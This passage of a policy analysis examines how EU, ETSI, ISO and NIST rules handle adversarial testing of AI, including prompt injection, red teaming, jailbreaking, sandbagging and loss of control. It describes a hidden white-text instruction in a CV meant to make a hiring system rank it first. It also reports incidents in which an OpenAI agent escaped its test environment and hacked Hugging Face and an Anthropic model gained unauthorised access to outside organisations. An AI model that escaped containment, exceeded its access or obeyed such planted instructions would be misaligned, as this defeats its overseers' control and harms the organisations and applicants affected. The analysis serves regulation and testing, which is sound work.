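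The draft does cover such attacks under other names. It defines direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the system instructions that push it away from its intended use. It also defines indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides the instructions in a document or web page that the system will read later. The second definition fits the white sentence in the CV exactly, and it applies whether or not the applicant had permission to upload the file. This improves on Article 15(5), which leaves both points to interpretation.

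The draft's list of terms doesn't define adversarial testing. A note says that adversarial attacks rely on crafting or selecting adversarial examples, and one of the headings under adversarial testing is "Identification of relevant adversarial attacks". A provider could therefore argue that adversarial testing means searching for small perturbations, and that prompt injection belongs somewhere else. But none of the headings in clause 11 mentions prompt injection, so there may be no other place for it. The text under the headings may well prevent this reading, but a one-line definition of adversarial testing would rule it out.

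The draft standard defines "model flaw", a term the Act leaves unexplained, as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. Read literally, this excludes weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. A note under the definition states that flaws exist independently of attacks, which must be what the drafters meant. Testers look for weaknesses before attackers use them, so the definition should read "that can be exploited".

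### Four pages on testing

The headings of clause 11 can be set against the questions that Articles 9(8) and 15(5) leave wholly or partly open.

| Question | Closest heading in clause 11 | Page |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Attacker knowledge assumptions | 38 |
| How much effort? | None; perhaps part of "Test design and execution" | 38 |
| Which attacks? | Types of cybersecurity testing; Identification of relevant adversarial attacks | 37–38 |
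| What counts as a pass? | Acceptance criteria | 39 |
| Who may test? | None | – |
| When must the provider test again? | Life cycle triggers | 36 |

The heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions" shows only that JTC 21 has taken up the question. The section under it could require testers to assume that the attacker has a full copy of the model, or it could have the provider choose an assumption and write it down. These would be very different standards, because an attacker with a copy of an image classifier can calculate which pixels to change, while an attacker without one has to submit pictures and observe the answers, which usually takes many more attempts.

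The lack of a heading on testers is less surprising, given the Commission's objection to requirements on a company's competence.

Going by its page numbers, the draft standard covers red-team testing and acceptance criteria in less than a page combined. Adversarial testing, with its four sub-headings, runs from page 37 to page 38. Page 39 contains the parts on model exploitation, "composite and red-team testing" and acceptance criteria, as well as the start of the next clause, on documentation.

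A short clause can still be strict enough for a provider to fail, such as "The provider shall repeat the test after every change to the model". But a page shared in this way has little room for separate pass marks for hiring software, exam grading and medical devices, so the acceptance criteria are probably general or tell the provider how to set its own. According to the scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security solution adequately achieves its goal. Anyone who buys the full text should first check whether the part on acceptance criteria contains them. If that part only requires the provider to set criteria before testing, it adds nothing to Article 9(8), which already requires this.

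The duty to test is in Article 9, but the draft's stated aim is to support Article 15(5). JTC 21 is writing a separate standard on risk management, prEN 18228. A provider that fully follows clause 11 may therefore gain a presumption that its system is resilient, but not that its testing satisfies Article 9(8). Annex ZA of prEN 18282 sets out which of the Act's requirements the standard aims to cover, and so shows how far the presumption could extend.

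### The missing robustness standard

Article 15 separates cybersecurity from robustness, which is a system's ability to cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies that nobody caused on purpose. The two overlap in practice. A camera system may misread a road sign because mud has splashed on it, which is a robustness problem, or because someone has put a sticker on it, which is a cybersecurity problem. A tester who photographs altered signs runs much the same test for both.

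prEN 18282 blurs the line further by defining an adversarial example without requiring that anyone designed the input, so the splash of mud would count as one.

It is unclear which draft standard now covers robustness. In late 2025 the title of prEN 18229-2 included "accuracy and robustness", but Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg public website on standards and quality, now lists its subject as transparency, alongside companion parts on logging and human oversight. Another draft, prEN 18281, covers methods for evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems. A provider that needs the robustness requirements can ask its national standards body where to find them.

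The gap matters because a provider that divides its tests between two standards could miss some cases. The security team might leave out road signs obscured by mud because mud is not an attack, while the robustness team leaves out signs altered with stickers because it considers stickers an attack. Both teams might then fail to test a sign half covered by a badly placed advertisement.

### ETSI's standard: finished, free and outside the Act

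EN 304 223, a finished European standard on AI security, already requires testing. It comes from ETSI, the third of the EU's recognised standards organisations, rather than from JTC 21. The standard sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, and grew out of a voluntary code of practice from the UK government. Following it brings no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission addressed both of its standardisation requests on AI to CEN and CENELEC, not to ETSI.

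The standard requires developers to test the models and systems they release as part of a security assessment. The organisations that operate the systems must test them again before deployment. A developer that released an untested model would therefore fail an audit. The standard also recommends, but does not require, using independent security testers whose skills suit the system.

EN 304 223 doesn't set a number of attacks or a pass mark, so a few hours of work might count as a test. It is no more exact than the Act about the amount of testing. But it is free to download, and providers can use it now. If an authority asks how a hiring system meets Article 15(5), a provider that followed ETSI's standard can at least point to a published European document, though it will have to argue the rest of its case for compliance itself.

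### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees the AI standards. The complaint relies on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. The group argues that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how. It asked for publication of the experts' employers, disclosure of consultants' clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests.

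If someone argued in a working group that, under the testing clause, testers should assume an attacker with no inside knowledge, the public can't find out whether that person worked for a university or for a company that would have to pay for harder tests.

#### Secrecy

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies that take part in the work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal other participants' identity or affiliation without consent. Even the newsletter that a JTC 21 task group set up to make the work more accessible states that ongoing projects are confidential. ETUC refers anyone who wants details to their national standards body.

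Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the minutes of one working group. The Commission refused in August 2025, saying it didn't receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no document listing affiliations. The claim about affiliations is convincing, because the committee's online platform doesn't list employers. The claim about agendas and minutes is less convincing, since five officials in the responsible unit can log in to the JTC 21 folders on that platform.

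The Commission's legal argument is stronger. A draft standard has no legal effect until it is cited, so the Commission doesn't yet regard it as part of EU law, and it takes the same view of the minutes of the meetings that produced the draft. The Commission also argues that publishing them would damage the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The two organisations told the Ombudsman that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

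In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards. It had not decided whether the public interest might also require releasing minutes and participant lists.

#### Paying to read the rules

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through their national members. In March 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards. On that reasoning, the public has been able to obtain EN 18286 through an access request since October 2026, but prEN 18282 will remain paywalled until it is cited too.

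This may be tolerable for most standards, but it is a particular problem for a standard on attacks, because the people best placed to find holes in clause 11 are security researchers, many of whom have never dealt with a standards body. As CEN and CENELEC emphasise, the enquiry is open to all interested parties through the national members. But a researcher has to know that it is taking place, find the right national body and comment, all within about three months. After citation anyone can ask to see the text, but improving it then requires a revision.

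#### The weight of industry

The dispute over JTC 21's membership extends to the national bodies that appoint the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the experts working on AI in three of these bodies, and Euronews reported that 56% were corporate in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

The Commission doesn't regard a strong industry presence as a fault, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would shut out everyone who works for a provider of AI systems. It would, and a testing standard written without anyone who has tested a commercial system would probably be a bad one. But that objection doesn't answer the request for disclosure,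 because requiring experts to name their employers and clients would exclude nobody.

The Commission also points to the funding and positions of other interests. EU grants to the four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment total about €4.2 million a year on average, for all standardisation and not only AI. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group.

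*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the consumer groups BEUC and ANEC, calls for a system that delegates no lawmaking and gives societal groups actual influence over the standards, beyond seats on committees. The first demand would be hard to meet for adversarial testing. If the legislature kept every choice that affects people's rights, it would have to decide how much knowledge testers should assume an attacker has, and amend the law whenever the answer changed.

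#### The skipped vote

The October 2025 decision removes national members' final vote on a standard. In an annex to the Commission's February 2026 reply, CEN and CENELEC described the usual sequence of enquiry, formal vote and ratification but did not mention the exception for AI.

Suppose, for example, that the enquiry draft requires a new adversarial test after every significant change to a system. Several national bodies vote in favour and send comments, and in response the committee changes "shall" to "should", so the test is no longer mandatory. Under the normal procedure, members would see the new wording and could vote it down, but on the fast track it could be published without another vote.

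A second vote takes time, however, and the standards were already late. National members did vote at the enquiry, and a negative result would have stopped the fast track. The Commission can still review the standard, and member states and the European Parliament can still object to it. These safeguards work best against a standard that falls short of the law. But the law doesn't state how much testing is enough, so a weakened testing clause might not fall short of it. CEN and CENELEC could meet most of the objection with little effort by publishing a list of the changes made after the enquiry.

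#### What the Ombudsman decided

Anjinho (2025) opened the inquiry in September 2025 by sending the Commission questions and asking to inspect its documents. The decision came on 25 November 2026, and the European Ombudsman announced it two days later.

Anjinho found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, meaningfully reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. Anjinho nonetheless stressed that transparency matters in any procedure producing measures so important to carrying out EU law. The decision encourages the Commission to use its existing means to press the standards bodies for more openness, and suggests ways to do so.

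The Ombudsman cleared the Commission's supervision but did not assess whether the standards are good. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to adopt the suggestions, which came four months after the enquiry on prEN 18282 closed. If the Commission acts on them quickly, outsiders may still learn how JTC 21 deals with the comments it received, including any on the four pages about testing.

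## General-purpose models in the EU: a code of practice in place of a standard

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice* (2025) stands in for one. The Commission released it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before Article 55 began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, and most of its rules on testing are in an appendix on model evaluations.

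Signing the Code is voluntary. CSET (2025) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI had voiced support for it, while Meta had announced that it would not sign.

The Code uses "Signatories will" where a standard would use "shall". Under its glossary, items after "including" are a minimum and items after "e.g." are only illustrations, so what signatories commit to depends heavily on which term a sentence uses. The glossary also defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Article 55 leaves open whose practice counts, but this definition suggests that it is that of the leading laboratories.

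### Which risks a provider must evaluate

Every signatory has to examine four risks, however unlikely it thinks they are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

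It must then look for other systemic risks, using examples that range from major accidents to child sexual abuse material. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could occur and evaluates the model.

The Code's measure on evaluations lists red teaming only as one example of a method, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps a person with a task. Benchmarks alone are not enough, however, because the same measure requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the appendix requires providers to test their safeguards "under adversarial pressure". The appendix's examples are jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals) and fine-tuning attacks (retraining the model to remove those refusals).

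The more a provider relies on its safeguards, the harder it must attack them in testing, though the Code doesn't quantify how hard. If only a filter prevents the model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the provider has to attack that filter thoroughly. The model's refusals matter little when the provider argues that the model lacks the biological knowledge to help.

### What makes an evaluation rigorous

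Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A provider may show this with large samples, repeated runs or steps to keep the test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider may show this by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions.

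All three are compulsory, but the Code's methods for demonstrating them are only examples. An auditor therefore can't fail a provider just for leaving out a test of statistical significance, and has to decide whether the other evidence makes up for the omission.

Reproducibility is hard to apply to open-ended red teaming. Suppose a tester spends a week talking a model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. A colleague can replay the successful conversation fifty times and count how often it works, so the provider can show that the attack is reproducible. The provider can hardly show the same for the search, because nobody can replay the week of guesses that led to the attack, and another tester might never find it.

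### Drawing out what the model can do

Poor testing can understate a model's ability, for example if the model refuses the questions, runs out of computing time or lacks a tool that real users have. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, such as allowing more computation per answer, connecting the model to tools or training it further. These techniques must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

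At a minimum, the testers must be as good at elicitation as the misusers in the provider's risk scenarios, and the test set-up must match how people are expected to use the model, with equivalent tools.

Testers thus have an attacker to imitate, which Article 55 doesn't specify. But the provider writes the scenarios. If its biological scenario features a lone student, its testers imitate a much less capable attacker than if it features a well-funded laboratory.

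The Code describes outsiders who might try to steal a model as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have major cyberattack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the company. An auditor could compare a security test with that description line by line. The Code has no equally exact description of a person who misuses the model.

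### Staff, time and access

An evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests three indications of this: a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. The Code probably goes further here than prEN 18282, the draft cybersecurity standard for high-risk systems, which has no heading on testers.

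The team also needs enough time, and "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most risks and methods. Those four weeks have to cover designing the test, debugging it and analysing the results, which may leave few days for attacking the model. The figure is only an example, so a provider that allowed ten days wouldn't automatically break its commitment, but it would need to explain why that was enough.

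Testers must have "adequate" access, which where appropriate includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one that doesn't refuse requests. Testers who see only the finished chatbot mostly learn how well it refuses, and much less about what an attacker would get after disabling the refusals. Providers must also supply computing power and engineers, partly to catch software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

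### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

In addition to its own tests, a provider must have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. They also need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models, proper information security and, if they see confidential information, an agreement to protect it. The provider must give them adequate access, time and resources, as it must for its own team.

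The Code allows two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on the risk in question. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases, and there must be no known difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. This exception is sensible for small updates, but a laboratory's most capable new model will seldom qualify.

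The choice of reference model is more questionable. A provider can use any model that was on the market before the Code appeared, even one never assessed under the Code, as long as the provider knows enough about the model and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The other exception is for a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the added uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The exception doesn't address the case where a provider's fees or contract terms deter every qualified applicant.

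After release, the provider must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It must publish its criteria for choosing the evaluators. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

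### The pass mark and the model report

The Code connects the test result to the decision to release, which Article 55(1)(a) doesn't do. For each of the four compulsory risks, a provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, though the provider decides where the tiers lie. It must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, add a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

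According to CSET, the main protection is that providers define their criteria beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. The deadlines only partly support this, because neither is tied to the start of testing. A provider must confirm the framework containing its criteria within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before release. It may also update the framework later, though it must log how and why. An auditor should therefore compare the date of the criteria with the date of the first results.

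The provider sets out its case in a model report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The main contents that bear on testing are:

- the detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of how the testers ran, scored and elicited each evaluation
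- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received
- available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows
- the reasons for choosing an outside evaluator, or for having none

Five samples are very few for adversarial testing. If a red team makes 2,000 attempts and 1% succeed, five random samples have about a 5% chance of including at least one success. The Code partly makes up for this by also requiring providers to include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and to supply more random samples if the AI Office requests them. A successful attack should therefore reach the Office if the company recognises it as important.

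The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it receives an interim version. No provision requires a provider to wait for approval. A provider must normally send an update on its most capable models every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment, it must finish that assessment before releasing the change.

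### What an auditor could check

An auditor could verify part of almost every provision from documents, but only someone who understands model testing could judge another part.

| Subject | From the records | By expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Evaluations exist for all four compulsory risks | Whether the scenarios are realistic and the list of other risks is complete |
| Rigour | Sample sizes, repeat runs, stored code and data | Whether the results predict behaviour outside the test |
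| Elicitation | Tools, computing time and further training used | Whether a skilled misuser would have got more out of the model |
| Staff and time | Qualifications, years of experience, working days | Whether they suited this risk and method |
| Access | Which model versions the testers received | Whether that was adequate |
| Safeguards | A log of attacks on them | Whether the attacks were strong and varied enough |
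| Outside evaluators | Contracts, payments, dates of the public call | Whether they were qualified and the search was serious |
| "Similarly safe" exception | Benchmark scores of both models | Whether the benchmarks would reveal a relevant difference |
| Acceptance | Tiers, their dates and any later changes | Whether the tiers and safety margin are strict enough |
| Model report | Delivery date, required contents, five samples | Whether the justification holds |

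The left-hand column lists enough for a real audit, and a provider could clearly fail several of its items. For example, a provider that has no evaluation for manipulation, or that sent only three samples, has not met its commitments. But most of the factors that determine how good the testing was are in the right-hand column.

The Code helps the expert somewhat by requiring signatories to keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for relying on a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method. They must also keep the description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release.

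### Why following the Code brings no presumption of conformity

The European Commission says the presumption of conformity is "unique to harmonised standards", so the Code does not offer one, contrary to CSET's description. The Code is a guide for demonstrating compliance, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has complied.

Neither the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard nor adherence to the Code is conclusive, but they differ in who has to prove the case. Suppose a provider gives a qualified team 20 business days, the team finds nothing, and the AI Office suspects that the attacks were too weak. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard that covered this testing, the Office would have to prove that the testing fell short of the law. Under the Code, the provider's file is evidence in its favour, but the Office may find it unconvincing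 and leave the provider to supply more evidence.

Not signing the Code may do little to free a provider from its expectations. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also uses the Code when it assesses the alternative methods of non-signatories. A provider with its own method should probably expect to explain, for example, why it has no outside evaluators.

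### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found that the earlier supervision had been very cooperative and that the new requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested.

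Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Office may evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on the provider's tests, if the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support this work. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Office could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

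OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn the most attention. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

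The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and security. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Formal proceedings could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says publicly that it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

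The Act is hard to apply to either incident because both happened during tests, and the Act exempts research activities. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far.

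The Code gives the Commission a better argument against a signatory. It requires risk assessment and security throughout a model's life, and it lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) among the measures to stop an unreleased model from copying itself out. A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's involvement. But the Code is a means of showing compliance with the Act, so if the exemption covers these tests, a promise in the Code may not be enough to support a fine.

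The AI Office's staffing is another limit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported, citing the New York Times, that the office's safety unit had only about 40 people. Most entries in the right-hand column of the table would occupy several of them for weeks.

### What the Commission has explained so far

The European Commission published two reports on the Code in October 2026. One of them, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, of 21 October, reports on a July workshop with experts from 19 organisations. The AI Office had proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The experts responded positively, with some concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and its criteria for financial and management independence.

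A score would describe an evaluator's financial independence better than a yes or no. The Code allows no financial dependence, but an evaluator that a provider pays for one project is in a different position from one that earns most of its income from that provider. A published scale could also move part of the independence question from the right-hand column to the left, since an auditor can check a score. However, the report gives only the Office's current views, which may change.

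The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It uses the ordinary meaning of the text, its context and its purpose, and turns the result into a detailed checklist. It doesn't cover evaluations, but the same treatment would be useful for the appendix on model evaluations, where "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art" appear in almost every paragraph.

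Another workshop, in January 2027, will consider embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves most of the design open, including what evaluators may publish, when a provider may redact their findings and who should grade them.

### A bridge to a standard, or too loose to enforce?

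One argument for the Code is that it was ready before the duty began, unlike the standards for high-risk systems. CSET judged it far more demanding than the industry's practice in 2025, when hardly any company had defined the level of risk it would accept. The Code can also keep up with the field better than most standards can. If a better evaluation method appears after a release and undermines the provider's justification for accepting the risks, the provider has to update its model report, and nobody has to amend the Code.

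GovAI, a research organisation, finds that the requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, so the results are hard to compare. If one provider reports that its model beat novices on a laboratory task and another reports that its model fell short of experts, a regulator can't tell which model is more dangerous. The public can tell even less, because the Code requires providers to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

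In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. But they call for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, along with public capacity to verify the companies' claims, so they evidently think the Code contains something enforceable.

They are right about that, at least for the records. The Code is too loose on the points that matter most, which are how strong the attacks must be and how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office could narrow both gaps through guidance and its own evaluations. But the Code will have to serve in place of a standard for a long time. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the work went as fast as it has on prEN 18282, the standard would appear around the end of 2030.

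## International standards and United States guidance

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is writing a specification on red teaming but hasn't published it. The specification could also give providers an accepted way to attack their own systems. NIST's recent drafts cover benchmarks and several other kinds of evaluation, but none is a guide to red teaming.

### Software testing applied to AI

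SC 42 covers testing in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. ISO published Part 2, an overview, in November 2025 as a 34-page technical specification that costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). SC 42 prepared it with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. It mostly explains how to apply the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 standards, which cover testing for any kind of software.

ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) lists two members of that family as normative references, one on test processes and one on test documentation. An organisation that claims to follow Part 2 must therefore also follow whatever Part 2 takes from them. The European draft prEN 18282 has no normative references.

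The tester first identifies what could go wrong with the system, then picks the types of test, techniques and coverage measures that suit those risks. Part 2 adds specialist tests for training data and for the model.

In the hiring example, one risk is that an applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The test plan records that risk, who will test for it and when the testing may stop. A test case then gives an input and an expected result. The input might be a mediocre CV with a sentence in white text telling the system to rank it first, and the expected result is that the CV keeps the rank it had without the sentence. The tester runs the case, logs the actual rank and files an incident report if it differs from the expected rank. If every item has a number linking it to the others, an auditor can trace the risk to a test case, a failure, a repair and a retest. The auditor can also look for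 risks that have no test case.

This works less well when nobody can write the test case in advance. A red teamer chooses each attempt after reading the last answer, so a complete list of inputs exists only after the testing ends. The expected result can also be hard to specify. "The CV keeps its rank" is easy to check, but "the chatbot gives no harmful advice" requires testers to judge every answer, and they may disagree.

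Coverage is harder still, because nobody can count all the ways to phrase a request. A software tester can report that the tests ran 90% of a program's branches, but a red team has no such total to measure against. It can report what share of a list of known attacks it tried, though the usefulness of that figure depends on how complete the list is.

The older standards can partly accommodate red teaming, since the one on test processes supports unscripted as well as scripted testing. A red team could plan some things in advance, such as the target, the time available and the harms to look for. It could log everything it tries and turn each successful attack into a numbered test case for later versions of the system. An auditor could then trace every attack the team made, but could not tell from the log which attacks it had missed.

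### Part 7: guidance on red teaming

None of the headings in Part 2 mentions adversarial testing or red teaming. SC 42 gave red teaming its own document, Part 7, and registered the project on 15 April 2025. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, still lists the project at stage 20.00, when a committee adds an approved project to its programme. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as an approved work item, under a working group that SC 42 shares with SC 7. National bodies still have to vote on the text.

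According to its scope, Part 7 will cover all types of AI system and contain:

- definitions of terms specific to AI red teaming
- risks, objectives and attack vectors, meaning the routes an attacker can take into the system
- methods for planning and carrying out the work, in line with the 29119 processes "as appropriate"
- procedures for documenting and reporting findings
- recommendations on where red teaming belongs in a system's life

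The scope of Part 7 offers only "guidance", while those of Parts 2 and 8 offer "requirements and guidance". If that doesn't change, Part 7 will contain no requirements for a provider to fail, but a buyer's contract could require a supplier to report its findings as Part 7 recommends.

A document that covers every type of AI system also has to stay general, because instructions detailed enough for attacks on an image classifier would be useless against a chatbot. Part 7 will probably be most useful for the work around the attack, such as agreeing on the objectives and writing the report.

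### Part 8: systems that answer in text

Part 8 is narrower, covering systems that take a written prompt and produce text, such as chatbots and tools that summarise documents. BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the proposal on its page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. According to the proposal, methods for assessing such systems are fragmented, and industry is increasingly asking for common ones.

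Singapore promoted the project in April 2026, when it hosted SC 42's plenary meeting for more than 250 experts from over 35 countries (Indiplomacy, 2026). Both the Indiplomacy report and MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* presented Part 8 as a new proposal, but Part 2 had listed it as part of the series five months earlier. ISO lists Part 8 at stage 20.00, the same as Part 7, and notes that a working group has prepared a draft.

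The proposal describes red teaming as an adversarial, dynamic process in which people or models use ingenuity to probe a system. It treats benchmarking as complementary and includes a plan to explain the strengths and limits of both methods.

Part 8 defines red teaming as safety testing through prompts only. The proposal excludes data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The stated reason is that governments and companies mostly do red teaming through prompts. But Article 15(5) of the AI Act names both data poisoning and confidentiality attacks, so the provider of a hiring system could follow Part 8 fully and still need other tests for those two.

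Part 8 will also not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal's promise of consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results. A provider that sends 50 prompts and one that sends 50,000 could both conform, and comparing their results would mislead readers. A fixed minimum would encourage providers to add weak prompts to reach it, but Part 8 could require them to report how many prompts they used, who wrote them and how they chose them, so that readers could tell when two results are not comparable.

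The proposal builds on Part 7, so a delay to one could hold up the other. The series could also end up with two meanings of red teaming if Part 7 includes attacks on training data and Part 8 does not.

### How an ISO text becomes European

An ISO/IEC document can bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act only after it becomes a European standard and the Commission cites it. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reproduced the internal dashboard of JTC 21, the European committee, which shows how international work enters its programme:

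- **Adoption.** JTC 21 takes a finished ISO/IEC text and issues it as a European one. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, on AI terms, became EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 in this way.
- **Parallel development.** The European and international committees work on the same text, usually with ISO in the lead. The standard on AI system logging is an example.
- **European drafting.** JTC 21 writes its own text, as it did for quality management.

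The dashboard states a preference for international work wherever possible, to save time and keep the rules from diverging. Even so, JTC 21 declined to develop two central standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO/IEC because of the "specificities of the European context".

ETUC's newsletter does not explain why, but much of the reason is probably the conflict over the meaning of "risk" that counted against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO's general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice usually means the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A hiring system that quietly rejects older applicants may seriously harm them with little effect on the employer's objectives. A test plan based on those objectives could omit this failure and still look complete.

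When Europe drafts separate standards, a provider that sells the same system in Germany and Singapore may have to plan and document its tests twice. On some subjects, JTC 21 also had little existing work to adopt. It had already adopted ISO/IEC's technical report on the robustness of neural networks, and according to a note on the dashboard, not much else existed because this was "the frontier of research".

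Adoption does not guarantee citation either, because a note on the dashboard rules out harmonising ISO/IEC 42001. Parts 2, 7 and 8 face a further obstacle because they are technical specifications, and a harmonised standard has to be a full European standard. Before Part 7 could support Article 15(5), a committee would have to turn it into a full standard and rewrite at least some of its guidance as requirements.

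Until then, Part 7 will serve mainly as evidence of established practice in the EU. It may matter sooner in the United States, because a large developer that promises to follow Part 7 in its safety framework under the California, New York or Illinois law would have to keep that promise.

### NIST's frameworks and its list of attacks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023 divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Generative AI Profile of 2024, which Texas law names, recommends red teaming among many other actions. Neither document sets a minimum level of effort for testers.

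In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", though some still use the old term, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST's November drafts therefore refer to "SI systems", which matters when searching for them. They also belong to a new numbering series, so a search for a document's old number may lead to an outdated edition.

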